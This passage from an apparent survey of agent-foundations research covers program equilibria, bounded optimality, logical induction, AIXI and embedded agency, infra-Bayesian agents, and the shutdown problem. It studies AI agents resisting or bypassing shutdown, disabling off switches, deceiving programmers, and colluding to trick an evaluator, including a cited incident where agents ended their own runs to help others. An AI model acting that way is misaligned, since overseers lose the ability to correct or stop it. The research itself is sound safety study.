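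Duclaux and colleagues ask how much two agents must know about each other before they cooperate. They measure transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about which opponent it faces, to 1, where it knows exactly. They also vary caution by setting a threshold, so that a program cooperates only if it assigns at least that probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. With a threshold of 0.8 and programs that learn about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 is enough, while programs that require certainty cooperate only at a transparency of 1.

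The numbers come from eight toy programs and one set of payoffs, so they are no guide to real systems. The sudden jump is also uncertain, because if the disputed proof searches succeed, high transparency still leads to full cooperation but no longer through a single threshold. A more general theorem in the same paper shows that if each player could always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, then reading code makes no difference, and pure program equilibria can produce only the Nash equilibria of the original game. Agents can therefore sustain cooperation, or collusion, only if what they see of each other helps them predict each other's actions.

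Designers can let people inspect both systems without letting the systems inspect each other, so human oversight need not create the transparency that helps agents collude. This separation is harder to maintain when the two systems are copies of one model, since each already has a great deal of information about the other without seeing its code. Duclaux and colleagues mention membership of the same model family as one of the partial signals that agents may have in practice.

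Agents may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to program equilibrium, such as a shared goal. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents pursued a shared aim of tricking their evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Such sacrifices look irrational only if each agent wants to do well individually. Agents that want the same thing have no dilemma to overcome, and hiding their code from one another would not remove the shared aim. Plans that use one AI system to check another usually require the two to be independent, and UK AISI lists as an open problem exactly what "independent" must mean for such plans to work.

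## Reasoning with limited computation from inside the world

FairBot acts only after searching for a proof, and the search may take more time than a real program has. The expected utility formula ignores this time because it assumes the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. It also assumes the agent stands outside the world it models. The agendas aim for a theory of good decisions without these two idealisations.

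### Choosing a program instead of an action

A chess program that searched every possible continuation would eventually find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian use the term *calculative rationality* for eventually returning what would have been the right choice when the program started thinking.

An obvious fix is to weigh the benefit of further thinking against its cost. Suppose a program with three planning methods is planning the cheapest route for a day of errands while a taxi waits with the meter running at 50 cents a minute.

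| Method | Thinking time | Saving on the route | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 minute | $5.00 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| Medium | 3 minutes | $7.00 | $1.50 | $5.50 |
| Thorough | 8 minutes | $7.50 | $4.00 | $3.50 |

Switching from the quick method to the medium one gains $2 and costs an extra $1, so it is worthwhile. Switching from the medium method to the thorough one gains only another 50 cents and costs another $2.50, so it isn't.

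The agent has to work this out too, though, and the meter runs while it does. Deciding which calculations are worth doing is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by giving the choice to the designer, who makes it once and in advance:

l* = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run

Here E is the range of environments the agent might face, weighted by their probability, and V is the expected utility of running the program l on M in those environments. "Arg max" means the choice with the highest value. A program that meets this standard is *bounded-optimal*. At least one program always does, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run, but finding one can be hard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and Russell and Subramanian didn't claim to know which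 of them plays the best tournament chess.

They could find the answer for a much simpler kind of agent, which runs a fixed sequence of decision rules and acts on the best recommendation it has when the deadline arrives. In their example, one rule takes 2 seconds and yields a decision worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second rule alone has a 30% chance of finishing before the deadline, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An agent that runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule has a decision worth 0.2 between seconds 2 and 7 and one worth 0.5 after that, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No sequence does better, though the 5-second rule alone does equally well, so the best programs omit the 7-second rule even though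 it yields the most valuable decision.

The designer doesn't need to know how the deadline is distributed. The machine can run a program built for a 1-second deadline, then one built for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this series does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline does on the slower machine. After 10 seconds, for example, the faster machine has done 40 seconds of the slower one's work. That is enough to finish the programs for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, which would take the slower machine 31 seconds in total. The last of these programs uses 16 seconds of the slower machine's computation, more than any program could use on that machine in 10 seconds.

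Bounded optimality gives designers a standard that a real machine can meet, which perfect rationality does not. Training a neural network is roughly a search for a bounded-optimal program, since developers fix the size of the network and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise a score. Russell and Subramanian prove a guarantee for agents that learn their rules. If each learned rule is within 0.01 of the best rule with the same running time, and the estimate of each rule's quality is within 0.02, the agent falls short of the optimum by at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.05. These bounds hold with high probability given enough training episodes, but the episodes must come from the environments in which the agent will later work. A program that is bounded-optimal for the wrong environments or the wrong utility function can behave terribly.

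The definition also leaves open what a program should believe about a calculation that it has not finished.

### Uncertainty about what follows from what one knows

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap with a box that has one input chute and two output chutes. The box contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a very complicated contraption that takes a ball and eventually drops it into one of the outputs. Probability theory can handle a reasoner that doesn't know which machine is in the box. But it assumes that a reasoner that does know also knows where the ball will come out, an assumption called *logical omniscience*. An engineer who has complete blueprints but no time to trace every lever is *logically uncertain*, and so is almost anyone who tries to predict what a plan or a piece of software will do.

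The assumption comes from the law of probability that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the reasoner must give it probability 0. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly give B a probability of about 10%, but the theory does not allow this.

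One could relax the law by letting the reasoner consider "impossible possibilities", such as a world in which the known machine drops the ball into the wrong chute, and discard each one when it finds a contradiction. The reasoner then needs starting probabilities for these worlds. Soares and Fallenstein report that in 2013 Hutter and colleagues defined a set with attractive properties, and Sawin and Demski proved that no program could approximate it. The reasoner also can't simply start with any computable probabilities and update whenever it proves something, because, according to Demski and Garrabrant, no computable set of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. It therefore starts without a single correct hypothesis, and its beliefs can change wildly as it learns more true mathematics.

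### Logical induction

The main advance since the agendas appeared is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence of mathematics has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Every day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. The traders are simple programs, each looking for a pattern that the prices don't reflect.

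A trader can make unlimited profits from a badly priced market while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one every day. If the prover confirms the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then, and afterwards makes a certain 50 cents a day.

Garrabrant and colleagues define *exploitation* accordingly. Each day, they value the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values are bounded below but not above. Under this definition, traders can also gain by spotting inconsistent prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable, but neither φ nor ψ can be proved or disproved. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once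 the prover proves "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining case.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a *logical inductor*. The older Dutch book argument for obeying the laws of probability was that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Avoiding all such bets is too strict a standard for a limited reasoner, because anyone who knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't can win such bets against it. The logical induction criterion protects the reasoner only from opponents whose computing time is also limited.

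Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Their construction first finds prices for day n at which a single trader's purchases and sales can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The trader's total gains are then at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never exceeds $1. Next, the construction combines all the efficient traders into one giant trader, giving each a budget and a share of the total that shrinks down the list. If any of them could exploit the market, the giant trader could too, so it is enough to find prices that the giant trader can't exploit.

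Suitable prices exist only because a trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, it would always profit. But if its orders change smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does neither, and the market can settle there. This also lets a logical inductor hold beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

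Many desirable properties follow from the criterion alone:

- Each price settles down eventually, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. If a price kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The reasoner learns to predict theorems before the prover reaches them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and no general proof shows that it always does so. The prover has to run the program on each input to check. After some point, the logical inductor gives high probability to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, however long the check will take.
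- If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the reasoner gives "the nth digit is a 7" a probability close to 10% for large n.
- The reasoner learns what its own current probabilities are, and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.

The last property is a probabilistic form of the self-trust that agents acting on proofs can't have because of the Löbian obstacle. It applies to one reasoner over time, so it doesn't show that a parent can trust a successor with a different design.

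Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It runs extremely slowly, and its guarantees concern what happens eventually, with no usable limit on how long that takes. No better version could fix this entirely, because no computable formula can give the day by which the price of any provable sentence rises above a chosen level below $1 and stays there. With such a formula, a program could decide whether any sentence was provable, which is impossible in general. The program would search for a proof while checking the sentence's prices against the formula. If the sentence were unprovable, its price would settle below $1 and so fail the check for some level.

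This is a serious limitation for a theory meant to support guarantees, because a developer who needs to rely on a system's beliefs today cannot tell whether the algorithm has run long enough for them to be reliable. The algorithm also can't direct its effort towards the calculation on which a decision depends, which was the problem that Russell and Subramanian started from. Finally, it doesn't supply the logical counterfactuals that functional decision theory needs. If a program provably won't take an action, the inductor's probability for that action goes to 0, and nothing guarantees sensible beliefs about what would have followed from taking it.

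Garrabrant and colleagues compare their logical induction algorithm with Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Nobody can run either one, but Solomonoff's basic idea of rewarding accurate predictors and penalising complicated ones is common in practical machine learning. It is reasonable to hope that the ideas behind logical induction will also prove useful in practice, though this is a more modest hope than a guarantee about a deployed system.

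### AIXI, an ideal agent outside its world

Solomonoff's theory also underlies the best-known definition of an ideal agent. His predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, added actions and rewards to obtain an agent now called AIXI. At each step it sends an action a to the environment and receives an observation o and a reward r. At step k, with the last step at m, it chooses its action by this rule:

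aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

At the end of the formula, each q is a program that might be running the environment, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum includes only programs that, when U runs them on the agent's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards in question, including those the agent has already received. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of its length, ℓ(q), so a program 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step m. Through the alternating sums and maxima, the agent considers everything that might follow each action, then its best next action in each case, and so on to step m. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes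 learning in this model as eliminating programs that no longer fit the history.

AIXI defines ideal behaviour, but nobody could run it, because no program can work out in general which programs q will ever produce the required output. Hutter therefore constructed a version that outperforms every agent limited to computing time t and length l, but it needs time of the order of t × 2^l. For agents only 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10³⁰¹. This does not count as a solution by Russell and Subramanian's standard, because Hutter's agent cannot run on the same machines as the agents it outperforms.

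AIXI also cannot include a world that contains a computer running AIXI among its hypotheses, because every hypothesis is a program and no program computes AIXI. Time limits do not solve this problem, because the time-limited version takes about 2^l times as long to run as the agents it outperforms, where l is the maximum length of their programs in bits.

A related problem is that the formula treats actions as free inputs from outside the environment at every step until m. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. The agent assumes that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. A robot that reasons like AIXI might have its processor in a basement that is about to flood. Even if it has watched water ruin other computers, it goes on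 choosing actions after the flood in every future it considers. It could learn that those actions would have no effect, but it can't represent the possibility that the flood would make it stop choosing or choose differently.

### The view from inside

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in mind. An embedded agent is more like a robot inside the game. It has no clean boundary with its surroundings, and it is smaller than the world it has to model. It can also reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

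Many of the standard guarantees about learning assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. An agent smaller than the world can't rely on this assumption. Some guarantees hold without it. For example, if a Bayesian agent gives one of its hypotheses a starting probability of 1/1,024, the agent's total prediction error, measured in bits, never exceeds that hypothesis's by more than log₂ 1,024 = 10. But the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and its estimates of averages and hidden causes may be arbitrarily bad. The known results on how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all assume realizability.

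Demski and Garrabrant anticipate the reply that every idealisation is impossible to run, and they accept that a good theory may describe something nobody could build. They object that AIXI defines intelligence using an agent much bigger than its world, whereas an embedded agent has to solve problems that AIXI does not have, even approximately.

Soares and Fallenstein draw two technical problems from this. One, *naturalised induction*, is the problem of finding a counterpart of Solomonoff's theory for an agent that is computed by its own environment. Solomonoff's theory specifies the possible environments (all programs), their starting weights (shorter programs are likelier) and the agent's score (how well it predicts the next observation). For an embedded agent, the possible environments should include only those that contain the agent, and nobody has a satisfactory way to list them or weight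 them by simplicity. The agent would also have to connect its experiences to a physical description of the world. One suggestion is to add a "bridging hypothesis", which might state that a certain camera signal appears to the agent as red. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is the right structure, and remark that babies do not seem to learn that way.

*Ontology identification* is the problem of finding, within an agent's learned model, the things its goal refers to. AIXI's goal refers only to its reward signal, so a capable agent of this type would do well by seizing control of the signal. To avoid that, a designer might score the state of the world instead. Suppose the goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. The agent uses whatever model best predicts its observations, and after some years of learning that may be a model of quantum fields with no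 list of atoms. The goal then has no clear meaning. If the old definition finds no atoms anywhere, every plan scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. If the definition matches some other feature of the model, the agent may pursue that feature instead.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls such an event an *ontological crisis* and argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving it before they can plan again. People get through these crises fairly well. For example, they still care about their families after learning that people are made of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because people's values attach to high-level concepts, which survive a change in their understanding of physics. This explanation doesn't give a designer a procedure, and Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens if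 the high-level concepts themselves change.

### Agents that must predict one another

When an environment contains other learning agents, assuming realizability (that the true environment is among an agent's hypotheses) can lead to contradiction. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each player considers every computable strategy the other might use and plays the best response. Working out that response requires averaging over all computable strategies, which no program can do, so neither player's strategy is among the other's hypotheses. Adding more strategies to the hypotheses makes the best response harder to compute, and it may fall outside them again.

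The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this as the *grain of truth* problem in 1993. They asked for a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. A Nash equilibrium is a trivial solution if each player is certain of the other's strategy from the start, but then the players have nothing to learn. For two decades, most results on richer classes were impossibility proofs.

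Reflective oracles, which had already appeared in the work on self-trust, provided an answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defined a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. An ordinary device of this kind would fail on a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A reflective oracle answers such a question at random. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that borderline case the oracle may give either answer.

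With such an oracle, an agent can treat other agents as ordinary parts of its environment, without a separate list of players. Randomising half and half is also the equilibrium strategy in the coin game, so the randomisation that removes the paradox produces the behaviour that game theory predicts.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used these oracles to give the first general solution. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, revised and extended it, because the earlier version had neither stated nor proved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem quite correctly. They construct a class that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs over the class. They then prove two results about where learning leads:

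- If the players know the game and repeat it forever, Bayesian players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.
- If the players do not know the game, they still converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium provided they use *Thompson sampling*. A player using this method picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again.

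The second result covers any computable game. It also shows that agents can learn about each other from experience even when none of them is larger than the rest.

The strategies are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current one is. Logical induction has the same weakness. The players also need to share one oracle that fixes in advance which of many consistent sets of mutual expectations they hold. Strangers with separately built machines would not have a shared oracle. And an agent with a reflective oracle still knows all the consequences of its beliefs, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, so the solution handles self-reference but does not solve the Rube Goldberg problem.

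An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect are in equilibrium, which would be a success by the theorems' standard.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents start with a Solomonoff-style prior over whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. An agent therefore has to predict its own behaviour and learn about itself as it learns about everything else. It then chooses an *embedded best response*, which follows a form of evidential decision theory. In the near-copy prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predicts both players can estimate from their history how likely they are to act alike, so nobody has to supply that probability. The main results are that idealised agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of one another and cooperate in ways unavailable to agents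 that model themselves as separate from the world.

These results depend on agents that nobody could run. They also depend on evidential reasoning, which has the weaknesses that XOR blackmail exposes. In addition, an agent that has learned to predict itself well has little evidence about actions it never takes, the same problem as in the cosmic-ray example.

An agent's predictions of its own actions are hard to justify. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines the most direct approach, which applies Solomonoff's prior to actions and observations together. It finds few useful guarantees about the actions, so it treats them as if an adversary had chosen them. Solomonoff's guarantees cover sequences that some program generates, but an agent that reasons with an uncomputable prior may choose a sequence of actions that no program generates.

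### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, avoids the realizability assumption in a different way. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, without specifying which is right, so a small agent can have a true hypothesis about a large world by leaving most of it unspecified. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected utility over the set.

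Suppose a delivery robot earns 5 for taking the road. Taking the bridge earns 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and the robot knows only that the bridge is open with probability between 0.4 and 0.9. A Bayesian robot has to pick a single probability. If it picks the middle of the range, 0.65, it values the bridge at 6.5 and takes it. An infra-Bayesian robot values the bridge at its lowest expected value, 0.4 × 10 = 4, and takes the road.

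The approach also answers Newcomb's problem without defining what counts as a copy. If the predictor is perfect, the agent's hypothesis allows two worlds, one with a full closed box and one with an empty one. The theory stipulates an infinite reward whenever the agent proves the predictor wrong. An agent that plans for the worst never counts on that reward, so outcomes in which the predictor is wrong don't affect its choice. Its worst case is $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one. The designer still has to build the predictor's reliability into the hypothesis.

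*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives learning guarantees for agents of this type. In each round the agent makes a decision, and nature chooses any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows, even one chosen to hurt the agent based on the history so far. *Regret* is the agent's total shortfall compared with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. The bounds still require one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, but a hypothesis counts as true if it allows whatever nature does, which is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability. The theory therefore relaxes the demand that an agent model its whole world, but the bounds don't address how much computation the agent needs, so they don't show that a real machine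 could do the calculations.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with conventional ones. Infra-Bayesian agents optimise worst-case performance, so an advantage there is less surprising than one in average performance would be. They can also become too cautious. If the delivery robot knew nothing about the bridge, its range of probabilities would run from 0 to 1 and the worst case would be worth 0. The robot would then take the road even if the road earned only one cent and the bridge, when open, earned a million dollars.

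## Designing an agent that accepts shutdown and correction

An agent's designers may give it the wrong goal or a false model of the world, and people then need to be able to stop it, however carefully it reasons. Russell and colleagues expected capable agents to make this difficult because an agent can't achieve its goal once it has been shut down, a point Russell later made in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

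An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. Suppose a delivery robot values each delivered parcel at 1, has 100 parcels to deliver, and faces a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off before it starts. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. If disabling the switch takes as long as two deliveries, doing so is worth 98, so the robot disables it.

Changing an agent's goals raises the same difficulty. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. Switching to U* is a loss according to U, so the agent has a reason to resist the change or to convince the programmers that they wanted U all along.

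Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to do more than tolerate correction. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must also be corrigible. They think penalising deception would not achieve this, because the agent would still gain from misleading people and would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of "deception" didn't cover. They want a design that gives the agent no reason to deceive in the first place, and they compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

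In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar count how many of the goals that fit an agent's training equally well would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. They consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or head for one of n states that it could keep returning to. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of those n states produces a new function that fits the training just as well, because training never covered these states. Under the new function, shutdown is no longer best if the agent cares enough about the future. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so with nine such states, at least 90% of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

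Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this turns a count of goals into a probability by treating every goal as equally likely. Trained systems generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it never saw an albino snake in training. This is a good objection to the 90% figure, but it leaves open how well a habit of accepting shutdown would generalise. Some leading models have recently resisted shutdown in artificial test tasks, and clearer instructions have usually reduced or stopped the behaviour.

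### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues narrow the question to an agent with a single button. They don't expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents, but they think a small formal model may help people understand corrigibility in general. In the model the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The *shutdown problem* is to combine them into one function U that meets five conditions:

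1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. But it is hard to choose how much shutdown should be worth. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if it continues, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can reduce that probability to 0.1 (by hiding a fault, say) or raise it to 0.9 (by behaving alarmingly), but either action lowers the value of its work to 9. The table gives the expected utility of each option.

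| Value of shutting down after a press | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

An agent that values shutdown too little prevents people from pressing its shutdown button, while one that values it too much causes the button to be pressed. The second failure may be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that people will press it.

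*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, recommends building agents whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would press its own off-button if it could reach it. The design would work as a tripwire, because an agent capable of escaping human control would use that ability to switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson do not consider the risk that the agent would manipulate people into shutting it down very serious. That view is easier to accept for an agent that can reach its own button quickly and harmlessly than for one that must first persuade somebody.

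In the last row of the table, where continuing and shutting down are both worth 10, the agent leaves the button alone. But if the agent wins a lottery and continuing becomes worth 1,000, it again has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from a cruder safeguard, a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. A very capable AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent to whether the safeguard goes off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, a correction term f(a) keeps the two cases in balance for every first action a:

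U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E[ … | … ] means the expected value given what follows the bar. To evaluate an action, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It estimates how well its work would go after action a if nobody pressed the button. Suppose the answer is 10.
2. It estimates how much U_S would give it if somebody did press it. Suppose the answer is 3.
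3. It sets f(a) = 10 − 3 = 7.
4. A press is now worth 3 + 7 = 10, the same as no press.

The probability of a press therefore makes no difference to the agent. An action that gave up 1 unit of utility to block the button would be worth 9 in both cases, so the agent never takes such an action, however small the loss. Because f(a) depends only on the first action, it can't affect what the agent does after a press. The agent then takes the action U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

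This design meets the first condition but fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Software that obeys shutdown commands takes slightly longer to write, so the project is worth 9.9 with it and 10 without it. If somebody presses the button, U_S is 3 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running. With obedient machines, the correction term f is 9.9 − 3 = 6.9, so the agent gets 3 + 6.9 = 9.9 if the button is pressed. With disobedient machines, f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so it gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. Because f fully offsets the loss from machines that keep running, the agent saves the time and writes software that ignores shutdown commands.

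It also fails the second and third conditions in a less obvious way. The agent ranks its actions as if it knew that nobody would press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching is worth 5. Suppose the agent can also build a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. It builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. If there were already an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would remove it.

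Soares and colleagues compare this fault to "managing the news", which critics accuse evidential decision theory of doing. The agent with the XOR blackmail letter paid $100 million for a similar reason. A better theory of counterfactuals might therefore fix the fault, which connects the shutdown problem to the dispute over decision theories. Soares and colleagues thought the machinery problem would be harder to fix, because compensating the agent is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids that problem but leads the agent to take bad gambles.

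Another difficulty in specifying U_S is that someone has to define what counts as shutting down. An agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people by dropping the controls at once, but dismantling everything safely might keep it running for days.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell look for a reason why an agent might want to leave its switch working. Their robot wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It has a plan worth U to the human, and three options:

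- It can act at once, bypassing the human. This is worth E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait and let the human decide. A rational human who knows U allows the plan if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where max(U, 0) is the larger of U and 0.

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is never worse on average than acting or switching off. Waiting is better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human's decision gives the robot information it can't get otherwise.

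Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, the human allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, however, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − ε) − 4ε = 8 − 12ε. This is more than the 4 from acting without asking only if ε is below one third, so a robot that believes the human errs more often than that will not wait.

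The robot also tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident in its plan. If it thinks the plan is good with probability 0.99 instead of 0.8, it waits for the human only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. At 0.999 the limit is about 0.2%, and a robot that is certain doesn't wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the designer's dilemma: a robot that is too certain has less incentive to let an irrational human switch it off, but one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful.

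A defender can make two replies, but both assume that the designers set up the robot's uncertainty correctly. One is that a robot that is certain and right does no harm by going ahead, and the other is that it could start with a wide enough range of hypotheses about what people want that it seldom becomes certain of anything false. Soares and colleagues had already imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The agent is willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but every hypothesis it considers favours drugging people, so it resists anyone who tries to switch it off to stop the drugging. Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that such agents may learn new values within their framework but would still resist changes to the framework itself.

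*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios of this kind, in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game. The safety argument depends on the whole range of hypotheses being right, and Carey suggests looking for systems that obey on a weaker assumption, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. The philosopher Sven Neth adds that a robot might not value learning, and that even one that does might fail to learn what people actually prefer.

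The basic game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber and colleagues, drops this assumption. Suppose that when an alarm is on, the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20. Its average value is −5, so a sensible human who sees the alarm switches the robot off. But the robot knows from a diagnostic log, which the human can't see, that the alarm is false. Acting is worth 10, while waiting is worth 0 because the human would switch it off. The robot therefore bypasses the human, even though the human made no mistake. The paper shows that even robots that help perfectly rational people sometimes avoid shutdown in optimal play. More communication never reduces the payoff that robot and human share, but a limited channel can make the robot defer less often.

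By the theory's standards, nothing goes wrong here, because the robot does know better. But people can't tell it apart from a robot that has misread the log, which is the main reason they want an off switch. A proof that the well-informed robot serves their interests is therefore of limited comfort.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

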